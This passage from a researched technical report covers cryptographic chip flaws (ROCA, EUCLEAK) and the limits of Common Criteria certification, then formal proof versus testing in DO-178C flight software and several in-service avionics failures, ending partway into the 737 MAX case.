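Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and began issuing new certificates for their keys. Officials had found no sign of fraud or identity theft, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Many other products used the same library. The researchers found vulnerable keys in 10 of the 41 laptops they tested, and estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

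### EUCLEAK and the timing of a division

A side channel is physical evidence, such as timing or electromagnetic emission, that reveals a device's secrets. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found one in the way Infineon's chips made signatures with ECDSA, a common method based on elliptic curves. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number k, called a nonce, and calculates

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

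Here d is the private key, h comes from the message, r comes from k, and n is a public constant. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns a single nonce can rearrange the equation to find the private key, because everything else in it is public:

d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n

The leak was in the calculation of k⁻¹, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by the nonce k (mod n). The chip found it with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides repeatedly until the remainder is zero. The number of divisions depends on k. If n is 101, for example, a k of 50 takes two divisions and a k of 62 takes seven. On Infineon's chips, the time each division took also varied, which revealed much more about k.

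Infineon had tried to protect the nonce by multiplying it by a random number, or mask, before the calculation, so that the timing revealed only the masked nonce. But the mask had just 32 bits, so an attacker could try all of its roughly 4.3 billion possible values, work out the private key each one implied, and check it against the public key. Infineon eventually fixed this by making the mask as long as the nonce.

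Roche carried out the full attack on the YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for signing in to websites, and on a smart card from the Chinese company Feitian. The attacker has to open the device and hold a probe over the chip for a few minutes. The equipment costs about €10,000, although Roche used a more expensive oscilloscope for the YubiKey. The calculations then took about a day, but Roche thought more engineering could cut this to under an hour. An attacker has to repeat the measurements for each website's key, and may also need the victim's password.

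| Product | Flaw | Certificate level |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon M7892 B11 chip | ROCA and EUCLEAK | EAL6 with ALC_FLR.1 (flaw-fixing procedure) |
| Platform of the Estonian card | ROCA | EAL5 with ALC_DVS.2 (site security) and AVA_VAN.5 |
| Infineon M7893 B11 chip, used in the YubiKey 5 | EUCLEAK | EAL6+ |
| Feitian A22 card, built on the M7892 B11 | EUCLEAK | EAL5+ |

Roche concluded that every Infineon security chip running the company's own library was probably vulnerable, and had been for more than 14 years. The chips went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations in that time. Most were at AVA_VAN.5, but Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), chips that guard the keys in computers, were evaluated at AVA_VAN.4.

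The 80 evaluations reflect very badly on the certification process, but the code received fewer than 80 fresh reviews. The evaluations covered only 19 chip models. The M7892 B11 alone had five certificates between 2012 and 2020, and a laboratory renewing a certificate has little reason to repeat the whole evaluation.

### TPM-Fail, Minerva and Titan

Other manufacturers had similar problems. TPM-Fail, published in 2020, described a timing leak in ECDSA signatures that affected a certified TPM from STMicroelectronics. Minerva, published the same year, described the same kind of leak in several products, including the certified Athena IDProtect smart card.

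Minerva's cause is unusually well documented, thanks to the certification papers. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reports that the card used a separately certified library from Atmel. According to its security target, the library had a secure set and a fast set of elliptic curve functions, and the fast set was not protected against certain side channels. The card's developers had probably used the fast set by mistake. If so, the library worked as its maker had promised, and the fault lay in how they combined two certified parts.

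In 2021 Roche and colleagues extracted a cryptographic key from Google's Titan security key, which contained an NXP chip. That attack needed about ten hours with the device, compared with a few minutes for EUCLEAK.

### Why the proofs did not cover these flaws

ROCA and EUCLEAK were both flaws in the algorithms and code of Infineon's cryptographic libraries. The proof required at EAL6 does not cover those algorithms or code, whichever policies Infineon chose to model.

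Even a model of access to the private key would not have helped. Such a model might list the chip's commands, and the proof would show that no sequence of them makes the chip output the key. That theorem would still hold under ROCA, because the attacker computes the key on another computer from N, which the card is supposed to publish. An access model covers which commands may use the key and rules out revealing it, but it doesn't cover how the chip generates the key.

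A code proof might have missed ROCA too. The obvious specification for key generation is that p and q are different primes of the right length and that N is their product, and Infineon's library met it. Formal methods could have exposed the flaw only if the specification had also required the library to choose almost evenly among all primes of that length. The proof would then have failed because the library's formula for generating primes did not meet that requirement.

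EUCLEAK exploits physical effects as well as code. A model of commands and replies leaves out how long the chip takes to reply and what it radiates in the meantime. Developers can add time to the model with the two-run argument used for data diodes. They would compare two signatures made with different nonces and prove that the chip runs the same instructions for the same length of time in both. The proof would fail for Infineon's repeated division.

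But such a proof assumes that a chip executing the same instructions gives off the same signals whatever numbers it handles. Janovsky and colleagues class the Titan flaw as an electromagnetic leak rather than a timing leak, so a proof about timing alone might not have ruled it out. Engineers have to measure the actual chip to find electromagnetic leaks.

### Do higher levels go with fewer vulnerabilities?

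Four or five famous flaws are weak evidence about certified products in general. To get a broader picture, Janovsky and colleagues at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic used sec-certs, a program that collects and analyses certification documents. They gathered 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates, and the program compared each product's name, maker and version with the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 products by hand and found that 89 percent were correct.

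The study found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates and 274 of the archived ones, or about 7 percent of the total. The affected products had 3,114 vulnerabilities between them, about 41 percent of which were already public when the product was certified. The most common types, such as buffer overflows, were much the same as in open-source software.

The group then looked for a relation between assurance level and vulnerabilities that became public while a certificate was valid. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation:

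- Between EAL and the number of vulnerabilities, the correlation was −0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.
- Between EAL and the average severity of the vulnerabilities, it was −0.28, so products at higher levels tended to have less serious ones.
- For the AVA_VAN level, the figures were −0.08 and −0.34.

The result for severity is mildly encouraging, but it does not show that evaluation made the products safer. A data diode and a database differ in much more than their assurance level, and simple products tend to get the higher levels. Average severity can be calculated only for products with at least one known vulnerability. A requirement to have a procedure for fixing flaws was associated with slightly more recorded vulnerabilities, perhaps because companies with such procedures report more of them.

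The study's bigger gap as evidence on formal proof is that the researchers left smart cards out of these correlations, because the industry rarely reports its flaws to the database. They had found only two vulnerabilities for the whole category, ROCA on 16 certificates and the Titan flaw on seven. Most EAL6 products are smart card chips, so the correlations mainly describe products that never needed a formal model. The study also tested nine individual assurance requirements, but not the one for a formal security model.

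### A taxonomy of evaluation failures

*SoK* (Patel, 2026) examines how vulnerabilities get through evaluations, which counting them does not explain. It sorts the ways evaluations go wrong into nine classes, following the order of the evaluation work. It draws on public documents and Patel's experience evaluating network and server products at an accredited American laboratory.

| Class | What goes wrong |
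|---|---|
| E1 | The developer draws the boundary of the target too broadly or too narrowly |
| E2 | The product cannot meet the protection profile it claims |
| E3 | The product behaves differently from its security target |
| E4 | Documents or test records do not support the verdict |
| E5 | The developer cannot account for cryptography that came from suppliers |
| E6 | Tests concentrate on what is easy to test |
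| E7 | The search for vulnerabilities is narrower than buyers imagine |
| E8 | The instructions do not lead customers to the evaluated configuration |
| E9 | The product or its settings change after certification |

Patel puts ROCA in E7. Evaluators have limited time to search, and no procedure can guarantee that they will find a kind of flaw nobody has thought of. EUCLEAK only partly fits E7, because timing leaks in ECDSA were well known for much of the time that laboratories were passing Infineon's chips. ROCA also partly fits E5, because card makers used Infineon's library and, according to Nemec and colleagues, did not receive its source code even for certification.

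Patel argues that developers could prevent seven of the classes by preparing better, but that E7 and E9 result from the way certification works. Formal proof could help with E3, where a product does not do what its documents claim, but only if the proof covered the code. It helps less with E1 and E8, which concern what the proof is about and how customers use the product.

The paper makes no claim about how often each failure occurs. Patel's experience was also with American evaluations against protection profiles, which assume much weaker attackers than chip evaluations do. Patel sees a further problem for products with machine learning components, because evaluators work through a list of claimed behaviours and a learned function does not come with one.

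### Did certification fail?

The case against certification is that outsiders found both Infineon flaws without the source code, even though chip makers pay for expensive evaluations and buyers expect the chips to withstand highly capable attackers. Nemec and colleagues worked only from keys that the cards had generated, after noticing that the primes were unevenly distributed. Roche first became suspicious because one operation visibly took a different time on each run. The laboratories had better access because, according to Roche, evaluators see the library's source code.

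The difficulty and expense of these attacks limited the threat from EUCLEAK more than the threat from ROCA. To use EUCLEAK, a thief needs the device, the equipment and considerable skill. ROCA required nothing from the victim except a public key, and breaking one Estonian key cost about $20,000 on average. A criminal might pay that to sign documents as a company director. Breaking 100,000 of the keys would have kept a million processor cores busy for about seven years, so nobody could have forged votes on that scale before the state reacted. The 1024-bit keys in some other products cost less than $80 each to break.

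The other reply is that certificates let people trace a flaw through the products built on a chip. For ROCA, the sec-certs program linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to them. But search tools like this did not exist in 2017, and the official channels worked badly. The researchers told Infineon in early February, but the Estonian government did not hear about the flaw until early September, shortly before local elections with online voting.

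In June, an Austrian company had sent EU governments a warning that named two affected card products. Janovsky and colleagues tried to trace the Estonian card from that warning. The references led them to more than a hundred certificates, but not to the Estonian card's. ANSSI lists a different certificate for the chip used in the Estonian platform. The products were connected by a shared library, so an investigator had to know to search for its version number.

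Repairs were also uneven. Laptop makers issued software updates for ROCA, according to CRoCS's *ROCA*, but many smart cards store their library in memory that can't be rewritten. BSI (2017) recertified the M7892 B11 at EAL6+ with the same RSA library. The next certificate, BSI (2018), allowed either that version or a newer one, and sec-certs shows the old version still listed as an option in 2024. Chips under the same certificate can therefore contain different libraries, so customers have to check which one they have.

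Infineon had a working patch for EUCLEAK within about three months of Roche's report. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own, and switched in May 2024. Kondziela (2025) confirms that the newer YubiKeys are safe from the attack in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, which describes work to reproduce it at the security company NCC Group. Owners cannot update older YubiKeys, but Roche still advises people to keep using them, because fake login pages are a much greater danger to most people than a thief with laboratory equipment.

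## How Level A flight software is assured, with and without formal proof

The main danger in flight software is an honest mistake by a developer, whereas security evaluators have to consider an attacker. DO-178C lets companies look for mistakes by testing, proof or both. Most rely on tests, but Airbus has replaced some of its tests with proof since 2002. This makes aviation a useful case, because companies can choose between proof and another accepted way of doing the same job.

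AdaCore, which sells programming tools to the industry, notes that DO-178C is not compulsory in the United States. The authorities accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly, and a company that proposed another method would have to persuade them that it was as good.

### How the severity of a failure sets the level

Safety engineers first work out what could happen to the aircraft if a system failed or malfunctioned. The worst outcome the software could contribute to determines its level.

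| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
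| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

An objective is something the developer must show, for example that the source code complies with its requirements. Where an objective needs independence, someone other than the author must do the checking. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires independence for 12 more. The number of objectives increases most from Level D to Level C, where developers must start verifying the detailed design and the code.

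One aircraft carries software at several levels. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) reports that maintenance software at Airbus is usually Level D or E, while warning software and fly-by-wire software, which turns the pilot's control movements into electronic commands, are typically Level A to C.

### From requirements to object code

Developers write high-level requirements for the software as a whole, then low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from. An invented example concerns spoilers, the panels that rise from the wings after landing to press the aircraft onto its wheels. A high-level requirement might be that the spoilers extend only on the ground. The matching low-level requirement might be that a function returns "extend" if the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and either the thrust levers are at idle or the pilot has selected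 reverse thrust.

Developers must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it. They must also be able to trace all code back to a requirement, which exposes code that nobody asked for. At Level A, they must also account for the object code (the machine instructions the compiler produces), because some compilers add instructions that match nothing in the source, such as checks on array bounds.

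Airbus forbade its compiler to optimise flight control code, so the code ran slower than it could have, as Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues (2012) explain in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*. An optimising compiler rearranges instructions to make a program faster, which makes them hard to match to the source. Without optimisation, each standard building block of the software always compiled to one of a few patterns, which engineers could verify thoroughly.

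Checking Level A code the traditional way is laborious. Airbus engineers tested every C function and assembly routine separately on the target hardware. They worked out the inputs and expected results by hand from informal descriptions, and colleagues then reviewed the tests.

### Modified condition/decision coverage

Testers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. For every decision in the code, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The spoiler decision has three conditions:

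on ground AND (levers at idle OR reverse selected)

There are eight combinations of true and false. One test in which the spoilers extend might be enough to execute every statement, and two tests give both outcomes of the decision. MC/DC takes four:

| Test | On ground | Levers at idle | Reverse selected | Extend spoilers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
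| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 isolate the levers in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate reverse thrust. A decision with ten separate conditions needs at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to cover every combination.

These savings leave gaps. In C, AND takes precedence over OR, so a programmer who forgets the brackets has actually written:

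(on ground AND levers at idle) OR reverse selected

This code passes all four tests, which achieve full MC/DC on it, but it would extend the spoilers in flight if the pilot selected reverse thrust. A careful tester would probably try that case, but MC/DC does not require it. Anyone trying to prove that the code meets the low-level requirement would find the fault, because the two expressions give different results whenever the aircraft is in the air and reverse is selected.

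### What DO-333 lets proof replace

The previous version of the standard, DO-178B (1992), classed formal methods as an "alternative method", so a company that wanted to use proof instead of tests had to negotiate with the authorities. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny et al., 2010) describes the effort to write proper guidance. According to Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012), the committee revising the standard began in 2005 and expected to finish in 2008. The committee published DO-178C and its formal methods supplement, DO-333, in December 2011. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) lists members from Airbus, Rockwell Collins and AdaCore, so people who hoped to use or sell formal tools helped write the rules for them.

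Under DO-333, formal analysis can replace reviews of whether requirements are consistent and whether the code complies with them. It can also replace many tests of the object code, including those against the low-level requirements. This comes with conditions:

- The method must be sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when the property may be false.
- The developer must state and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
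- If the proof concerns source code, the developer must show that the property still holds after compilation.

Test coverage does not apply to a proof, because a proof does not run the code. DO-333 therefore replaces test coverage with four other checks, described in *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013). The developer must show that the evidence covers every requirement, that the requirements are complete, that data flows only where the design intends, and that there is no extraneous code.

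A small Airbus function that Brahmi and colleagues describe illustrates the second of these checks. It reports the status of a data transfer by reading two bits from a hardware register. Its contract, a formal low-level requirement, has three cases: 

- if the busy bit is set, the function returns "busy"; 
- if the busy bit is clear and the error bit is set, it returns "error"; 
- if both are clear, it returns "OK". 

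A tool can confirm that the cases cover all four combinations of the bits and never overlap. The contract also requires the function to read the register exactly once, presumably because a second reading could differ if the transfer finished in between.

Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot find all missing requirements. DO-333 also leaves the search for extraneous code to people, because a formal tool precise enough to be practical would miss some of it.

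### Qualifying the proof tools

A company that relies on a tool's output instead of checking by hand has to show that the tool can be trusted. DO-330, another document published with DO-178C, sets five qualification levels, from TQL-5, the easiest, for tools that can miss an error but cannot introduce one, to TQL-1, the hardest, for tools that could put an error into Level A software.

Airbus qualified its early formal tools under the older DO-178B rules. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels et al., 2009) explains that this meant running each tool on a representative set of cases and checking the answers. Airbus therefore relied partly on testing to justify its trust in a prover that replaced tests. This circularity is limited because the same prover checks thousands of functions, which gives engineers many chances to notice a bad answer. But a bug that made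 it accept false statements could go unnoticed for a long time.

Wagner and Cofer (2017), in a project for NASA, studied a way to avoid qualifying the prover. The prover outputs its argument as a proof certificate, and a separate program checks each step. Checking a proof is much simpler than finding one, so the checker can be small, and the company could qualify it instead. In related projects for NASA, researchers carried out trial qualifications of several formal tools and published the paperwork for applicants and authorities to study.

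### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus calls its replacement for unit testing "unit proof". An engineer writes a formal contract for each C function during design, a programmer writes the function, and a tool tries to prove that the function fulfils the contract. When one function calls another, the tool relies on a description of the second function instead of its code. This keeps each proof small, but it means unit proof does not show that the functions work together correctly.

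The first tool, Caveat, came from the French research organisation CEA. Airbus used it on parts of the A380, and later the A350 and the A400M military transport. By 2010, Caveat could complete 96 percent of proofs automatically, but it was becoming obsolete. *From 80% to 99%*, by Correnson (2017) of CEA, describes the difficulty of replacing it. The new tool, Frama-C/WP, automated fewer than half of the proofs in its first trials in 2011. Its average across 15 Airbus modules rose to 83 percent in 2012 and reached Caveat's 96 percent in 2014, about three years after those trials. The average was 98 percent in 2016, and Airbus deployed the tool in 2017. Aircraft stay in service for decades, so a company that adopts proof has to expect to replace its tools.

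The best figures on the new process are in slides by Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues (2019), *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering*. About 60 developers had used it for two years on three new products containing 3,315 C functions. They proved 98.5 percent of the functions and tested the remaining 50 or so. They also tested 230 assembly routines, which the prover could not handle, so unit proof covered about 92 percent of all units.

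Proving the functions took little manual work. Engineers had to write loop invariants, statements that remain true on every pass through a loop, for 336 of them, and had to guide part of the proof by hand for only 75. Each developer first took a 12-day course, which came to about three person-years of training for the whole group. Writing good contracts was harder than the proof statistics suggest, because some designs needed more rework than expected and programmers sometimes wrote the code before the contract.

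### Run-time errors, timing and compilation

Airbus uses other formal tools for properties that unit proof does not cover.

| Tool | What it establishes | What it replaces or reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Astrée | The program has no run-time errors, such as overflows | Code reviews, and some testing |
| aiT | An upper limit on how long a task takes | Measurement combined with analysis |
| Fluctuat | Limits on rounding errors | Analysis by hand |
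| CompCert | The object code behaves as the source code does | Tracing source code to object code |

Astrée uses abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges of possible values instead of single values. For the faulty midpoint function, an analyser correctly warns that lo + hi may overflow. But an analyser that tracks only ranges also gives a false alarm for the correct version, lo + (hi − lo) / 2. The ranges don't record that lo is never greater than hi, so the analyser adds the largest possible lo to the largest possible half-difference and gets about 3.2 billion, above the 32-bit limit.

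Astrée would be useless if it raised too many false alarms, so its developers specialised it for the kind of control program that Airbus generates from diagrams. Souyris and colleagues report that it could analyse 500,000 lines of this code with almost no false alarms. Airbus was slower to use Astrée for certification credit. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues wrote that Airbus ran it before certification, while the company's tools for timing, stack memory and data flow already earned credit.

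Flight control software has to finish each cycle on time, but a modern processor takes longer to execute the same instruction when the data it needs is not in its cache. Measuring a few runs could miss the slowest case. The analysis tool aiT uses a detailed model of the processor to calculate an upper limit on the program's running time, which is reliable only if the model is accurate. If aiT cannot determine which element of a table the program will read, it has to allow for any address in memory, which can make the limit far too high. Engineers can supply the range of the index, but that range is then an assumption that someone must justify.

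CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that the object code it generates behaves as the source code prescribes. A proof about the source code therefore also applies to the program that runs on the aircraft. CompCert also makes some optimisation acceptable, since developers no longer have to rely on recognising fixed patterns in the object code.

### Dassault and Rockwell Collins

Dassault Aviation, which makes Falcon business jets, had experimented with formal methods in avionics since 1989, as *ESTEREL* describes. From 2004 it tried using them to check robustness, meaning that flight control software still behaves properly when it receives abnormal inputs. The software came in units of about 50,000 lines, with a few hundred assertions to check, most of which required a value to stay within a range. Abstract interpretation proved about 85 percent of the assertions, and automatic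 theorem provers dealt with the rest.

Moy and Ledinot report that checking the assertions by hand took about a person-month for every release. Setting up the formal analysis also took about a person-month, but the model verifiers could then rerun it themselves until the algorithms changed substantially. Dassault therefore saved no time on the first release and roughly a person-month on each later one. These figures compare proof with manual analysis rather than with testing, because Dassault had judged tests of these assertions too costly and inconclusive.

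*Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* reviews the many projects on which Rockwell Collins, a large American avionics supplier, tried formal methods. The company said it used them on flight software to find defects early, increase confidence and satisfy certification objectives. Finding defects early does not depend on DO-333, since a company can use a formal tool to find mistakes and then certify the software with ordinary tests.

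Two of the company's engineers, Cofer and Miller, showed in a 2014 report for NASA what the certification evidence could look like. They applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system with two channels. Model checking explores every state that a design can reach. In a hypothetical system of this kind, pressing a transfer button might activate the standby channel at once, while the message that deactivates the other channel arrives a moment later. A tester might never check that moment, but a model checker used to verify that only one channel is ever active would find it and list the steps leading up to it.

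Cofer and Miller meant their studies as worked examples for applicants and did not attempt a complete certification. They show that formal evidence can fit the objectives of DO-178C, but do not measure what a company would save on a real product.

### What Level A costs

Estimates of verification cost differ a lot in quality. Moy and Ledinot repeat a claim from a NASA call for research proposals that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. This is an upper figure rather than an average. If it were typical, verification would make up about 88 percent of development cost. Brahmi and colleagues put the share at about 70 percent at Airbus, or a little over twice the cost of everything else. Their figure is better because it describes one company's practice, although they do not explain how they calculated it.

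Neither figure shows how much more Level A costs than a lower level. Measuring that would require comparing similar software developed to two different levels, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Claims that Level A costs some multiple of Level C are therefore rules of thumb. Judging by the number of objectives, the step from Level B to Level A appears fairly modest, since Level B already requires 69 of the 71. The extra cost presumably comes from MC/DC, tracing the object code and the additional independent checks, which add staff time but few objectives.

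The savings from proof are also uncertain. Airbus set out to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 percent. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues reported that it had not reached this target. They were "very confident" of reaching 50 percent on two medium-sized projects, but had no definite measurements. According to the 2019 slides, the projects kept to schedule and Airbus was seeing the benefits it expected, but the slides also give no cost figure. Most of these reports come from Airbus staff who developed or promoted the methods. Still, Airbus had made the process compulsory for new avionics software developed in-house, which it is unlikely to have done if proof had cost more than testing.

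### Why most companies still test

Projects that used DO-333 are not publicly listed the way Common Criteria certificates are, so outsiders cannot count them. The evidence suggests that formal credit is established at Airbus and uncommon elsewhere. *The Bourgeois Gentleman, Engineering and Formal Methods* (Lecomte, 2020), which discusses industry in general, calls industrial uses of formal methods exceptions to the rule. It mentions a lack of trained staff, difficulty fitting the methods into existing processes and no explicit market demand.

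AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) reports that the compiler has qualified for use on a computer in ATR 42 and 72 regional airliners. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, says this is the first time anyone could claim certification credit under DO-178C and DO-333 from using a compiler. The credit can replace some tests of object code, because a proof about the source code now carries over to the object code. The CompCert website describes the qualification as "a huge effort", and it came 14 years after Airbus engineers published their evaluation of CompCert for flight control software. Airbus provided guidance and owns half of ATR, so even this advance did not extend formal credit far beyond Airbus, where it has usually been earned.

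Tool vendors are trying to widen the market. AbsInt offers a kit to make later qualifications cheaper, and *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software* (Pothon and Ochem, 2025) includes DO-333 in its developers' guide to the standards.

Proof also replaces only some of the testing. DO-178C still requires the software to be tested on the real hardware, and Souyris and colleagues point out that these tests also find faults in the hardware, which is often new on a new aircraft. A company that adopts unit proof therefore still needs its test equipment and the people who run it.

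The biggest obstacle is probably the initial investment. Airbus developed its own design languages and compilers, worked with CEA for more than a decade and trained dozens of developers. It can spread that cost over every new in-house product, but a supplier that makes one or two devices can't. If the supplier already has code with informal requirements and a complete set of tests, it would have to write formal contracts for all its functions before proof could save it anything. It also knows how to satisfy the authorities with tests.

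## Failures in service of flight software and its requirements

Suppliers that test their flight software instead of proving it correct have an excellent safety record. People often say that investigators have never traced a fatal airliner accident to certified software that failed to meet its requirements. If so, code proof might have saved money or prevented some incidents, but could not have prevented any of the fatal accidents.

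### Where the claim comes from

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, wrote that "no crash in passenger service has been ascribed to software error". Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, made the same claim about hull losses (accidents that destroy an aircraft or damage it beyond repair). Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, said only that there seemed to have been "very few incidents" in which software failed to satisfy its requirements. The popular version of these claims is that there have been no such incidents.

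Both engineers wrote before the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which killed 346 people after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Those accidents make it hard to maintain that software error has never caused a crash, unless "error" means only a departure from the requirements. That narrower claim still seems to hold, because the 737 MAX software did what Boeing had specified.

But the narrower claim leaves out a lot. Daniels gives several examples of software that met unsafe requirements, including a 1993 accident in Warsaw in which a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of a runway and two people died. As in the invented spoiler example, the software kept the spoilers and reverse thrust off until it detected that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft landed on one main wheel first, on a wet runway, and the braking systems came on about nine seconds later. The official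 investigation mainly blamed the crew's decisions, so this accident does not count against either version of the claim.

The five cases below are better documented than most.

| Case | Harm | Software level | Did the code meet its requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia Airlines 124 (2005) | None | Unclear | Disputed |
| Qantas 72 (2008) | At least 119 injured | Level 1, the forerunner of Level A | Yes, but the design fell short |
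| Boeing 787 generators (2015) | None known | Unclear | Probably not |
| Boeing 737 MAX (2018 and 2019) | 346 killed | Unclear | Yes |
| Airbus A320 family (2025) | 22 slightly injured | Probably Level A | Unknown |

### Malaysia Airlines 124

On 1 August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing away from Perth, Australia, when its nose pitched up. The aircraft rose to about 41,000 feet while its indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots, which set off the stall warning. The captain disconnected the autopilot, flew manually and returned to Perth.

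The cause was a unit that measured the aircraft's motion with six accelerometers. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed what happened in ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007):

- In June 2001 accelerometer 5 failed and began to give falsely high readings, so the software stopped using it.
- After the unit's power had been off and on again, the software no longer recognised that accelerometer 5 was faulty. The maintenance computer had a record of the failure, but the software did not check it when starting up.
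- In August 2005 accelerometer 6 failed. The software excluded it and started using accelerometer 5 again.

The error had been in the software since the first version. Other functions in version 3 suppressed it until a 1998 update, meant to make workshop repairs easier, exposed it again. The developers had tested the software against its original requirements, but no test included two failures with a restart in between.

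Experts differ on whether the fault was in the requirements or the code. Rushby wrote that essentially all flight software failures come from improper requirements and none from programming errors. Johnson and Holloway examined this flight in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* and concluded that the requirement was poorly implemented. If they are right, certified software failed to meet its requirements on a passenger flight, and the narrow claim holds only because nobody died.

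An attempted proof could have exposed the error if the requirement had been that the software never uses an accelerometer it has already found to be faulty. The proof would have failed at the restart, where the software loses track of which accelerometers are faulty. But if engineers had modelled only the period between one start and the next, the proof would have succeeded despite the error.

The main flight computer compared the bad readings with those from a backup unit, which softened the first pitching movement. Boeing's analysis had indicated that the errors this check guarded against could not occur, but the company had kept it anyway. Within a month, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to go back to version 3.

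### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched down, throwing most people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that at least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

One of the aircraft's three air data units had started to send false readings, or spikes. The flight computers used these units to find the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, which gives warning of a stall. Their software filtered the readings as follows:

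- Normally it averaged the readings from units 1 and 2.
- If either reading suddenly differed from the other two, it used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- After 1.2 seconds it accepted the next readings as valid.

This worked well for a single short spike. On Qantas 72, a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. In the ATSB's reconstruction, unit 1 was sending 50.6 degrees and unit 2 the correct 2.3 degrees, so the software used an average of about 26 degrees. That value indicated an imminent stall, so the computer moved the elevators by 10 degrees to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

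The software had the highest level in DO-178A, and ATSB investigators found that its commands were consistent with its design. A proof that the code matched its detailed requirements would therefore have succeeded. Airbus had also required the aircraft to behave acceptably if one of the three angle-of-attack values ran away, which the filter arguably did not ensure. A design proof could have exposed the flaw if it had assumed that a faulty unit could send any sequence of values. A model checker, for instance, could have found the two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

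Somebody would have had to think of including repeated spikes, though. Airbus knew that spikes occurred but had seen very few on any one flight, and the unit's manufacturer had not identified this kind of failure. The ATSB noted that research on automated safety analysis had concentrated on permanent faults rather than intermittent ones.

Airbus had written the functional requirements in a formal graphical language and generated much of the code from them. This reduced the risk of coding errors, but the filter was a late change. A test flight in December 1991 had revealed a problem with the original version, which was copied from the A320, and Airbus added the 1.2-second rule while fixing it. European regulators told the ATSB that a certifying authority would not usually look closely at such a change.

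The ATSB classed the failure as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic" and judged its frequency, once in 28 million flight hours, acceptable for that class. Airbus had set a stricter target of less than once in a billion hours. One event is too few to estimate a rate confidently, but it suggests that the original calculation was badly wrong. That calculation covered two units failing together, but the failure of one unit was enough to cause the accident.

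### The Boeing 787 generator counter

FAA (2015) ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power on their Boeing 787s periodically. An aircraft powered continuously for 248 days could lose all its AC power because a counter in the software of the generator control units would overflow. According to IndustryWeek's *FAA Warns Boeing 787 Bug Could Shut Off Aircraft Power*, Boeing itself had found the problem, and the failure could happen in any phase of flight.

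The figure of 248 days suggests that the counter was a signed 32-bit integer that went up by one every hundredth of a second, since such a counter overflows after about 248.6 days. This would be the same kind of fault as in the midpoint function, except that a test would have to run for eight months to reach it.

Redundancy works well against random hardware failures, but the four generator control units gave no protection against this fault because they ran identical software. If they all started at the same time, their counters would overflow together, and all four would go into a fail-safe mode that cut off the power.

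A tool such as Astrée is designed to find this kind of error. It must prove that adding one to the counter never takes it past its maximum, which nothing in the program would guarantee. Engineers could have made the proof succeed by assuming that airlines would restart the units more often than every 248 days, but DO-333 would have required them to state and justify that assumption. The developer could then have passed it on to the airlines as a maintenance rule, as the FAA's order did.

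The requirements are not public, but they presumably did not call for the generators to shut down after eight months. Of the five cases, the 787 is therefore the most likely to have involved a plain coding error. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the periodic shutdowns with new software.

### The 737 MAX and its hazard classification

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled near a stall. Boeing compensated with a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle of attack was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

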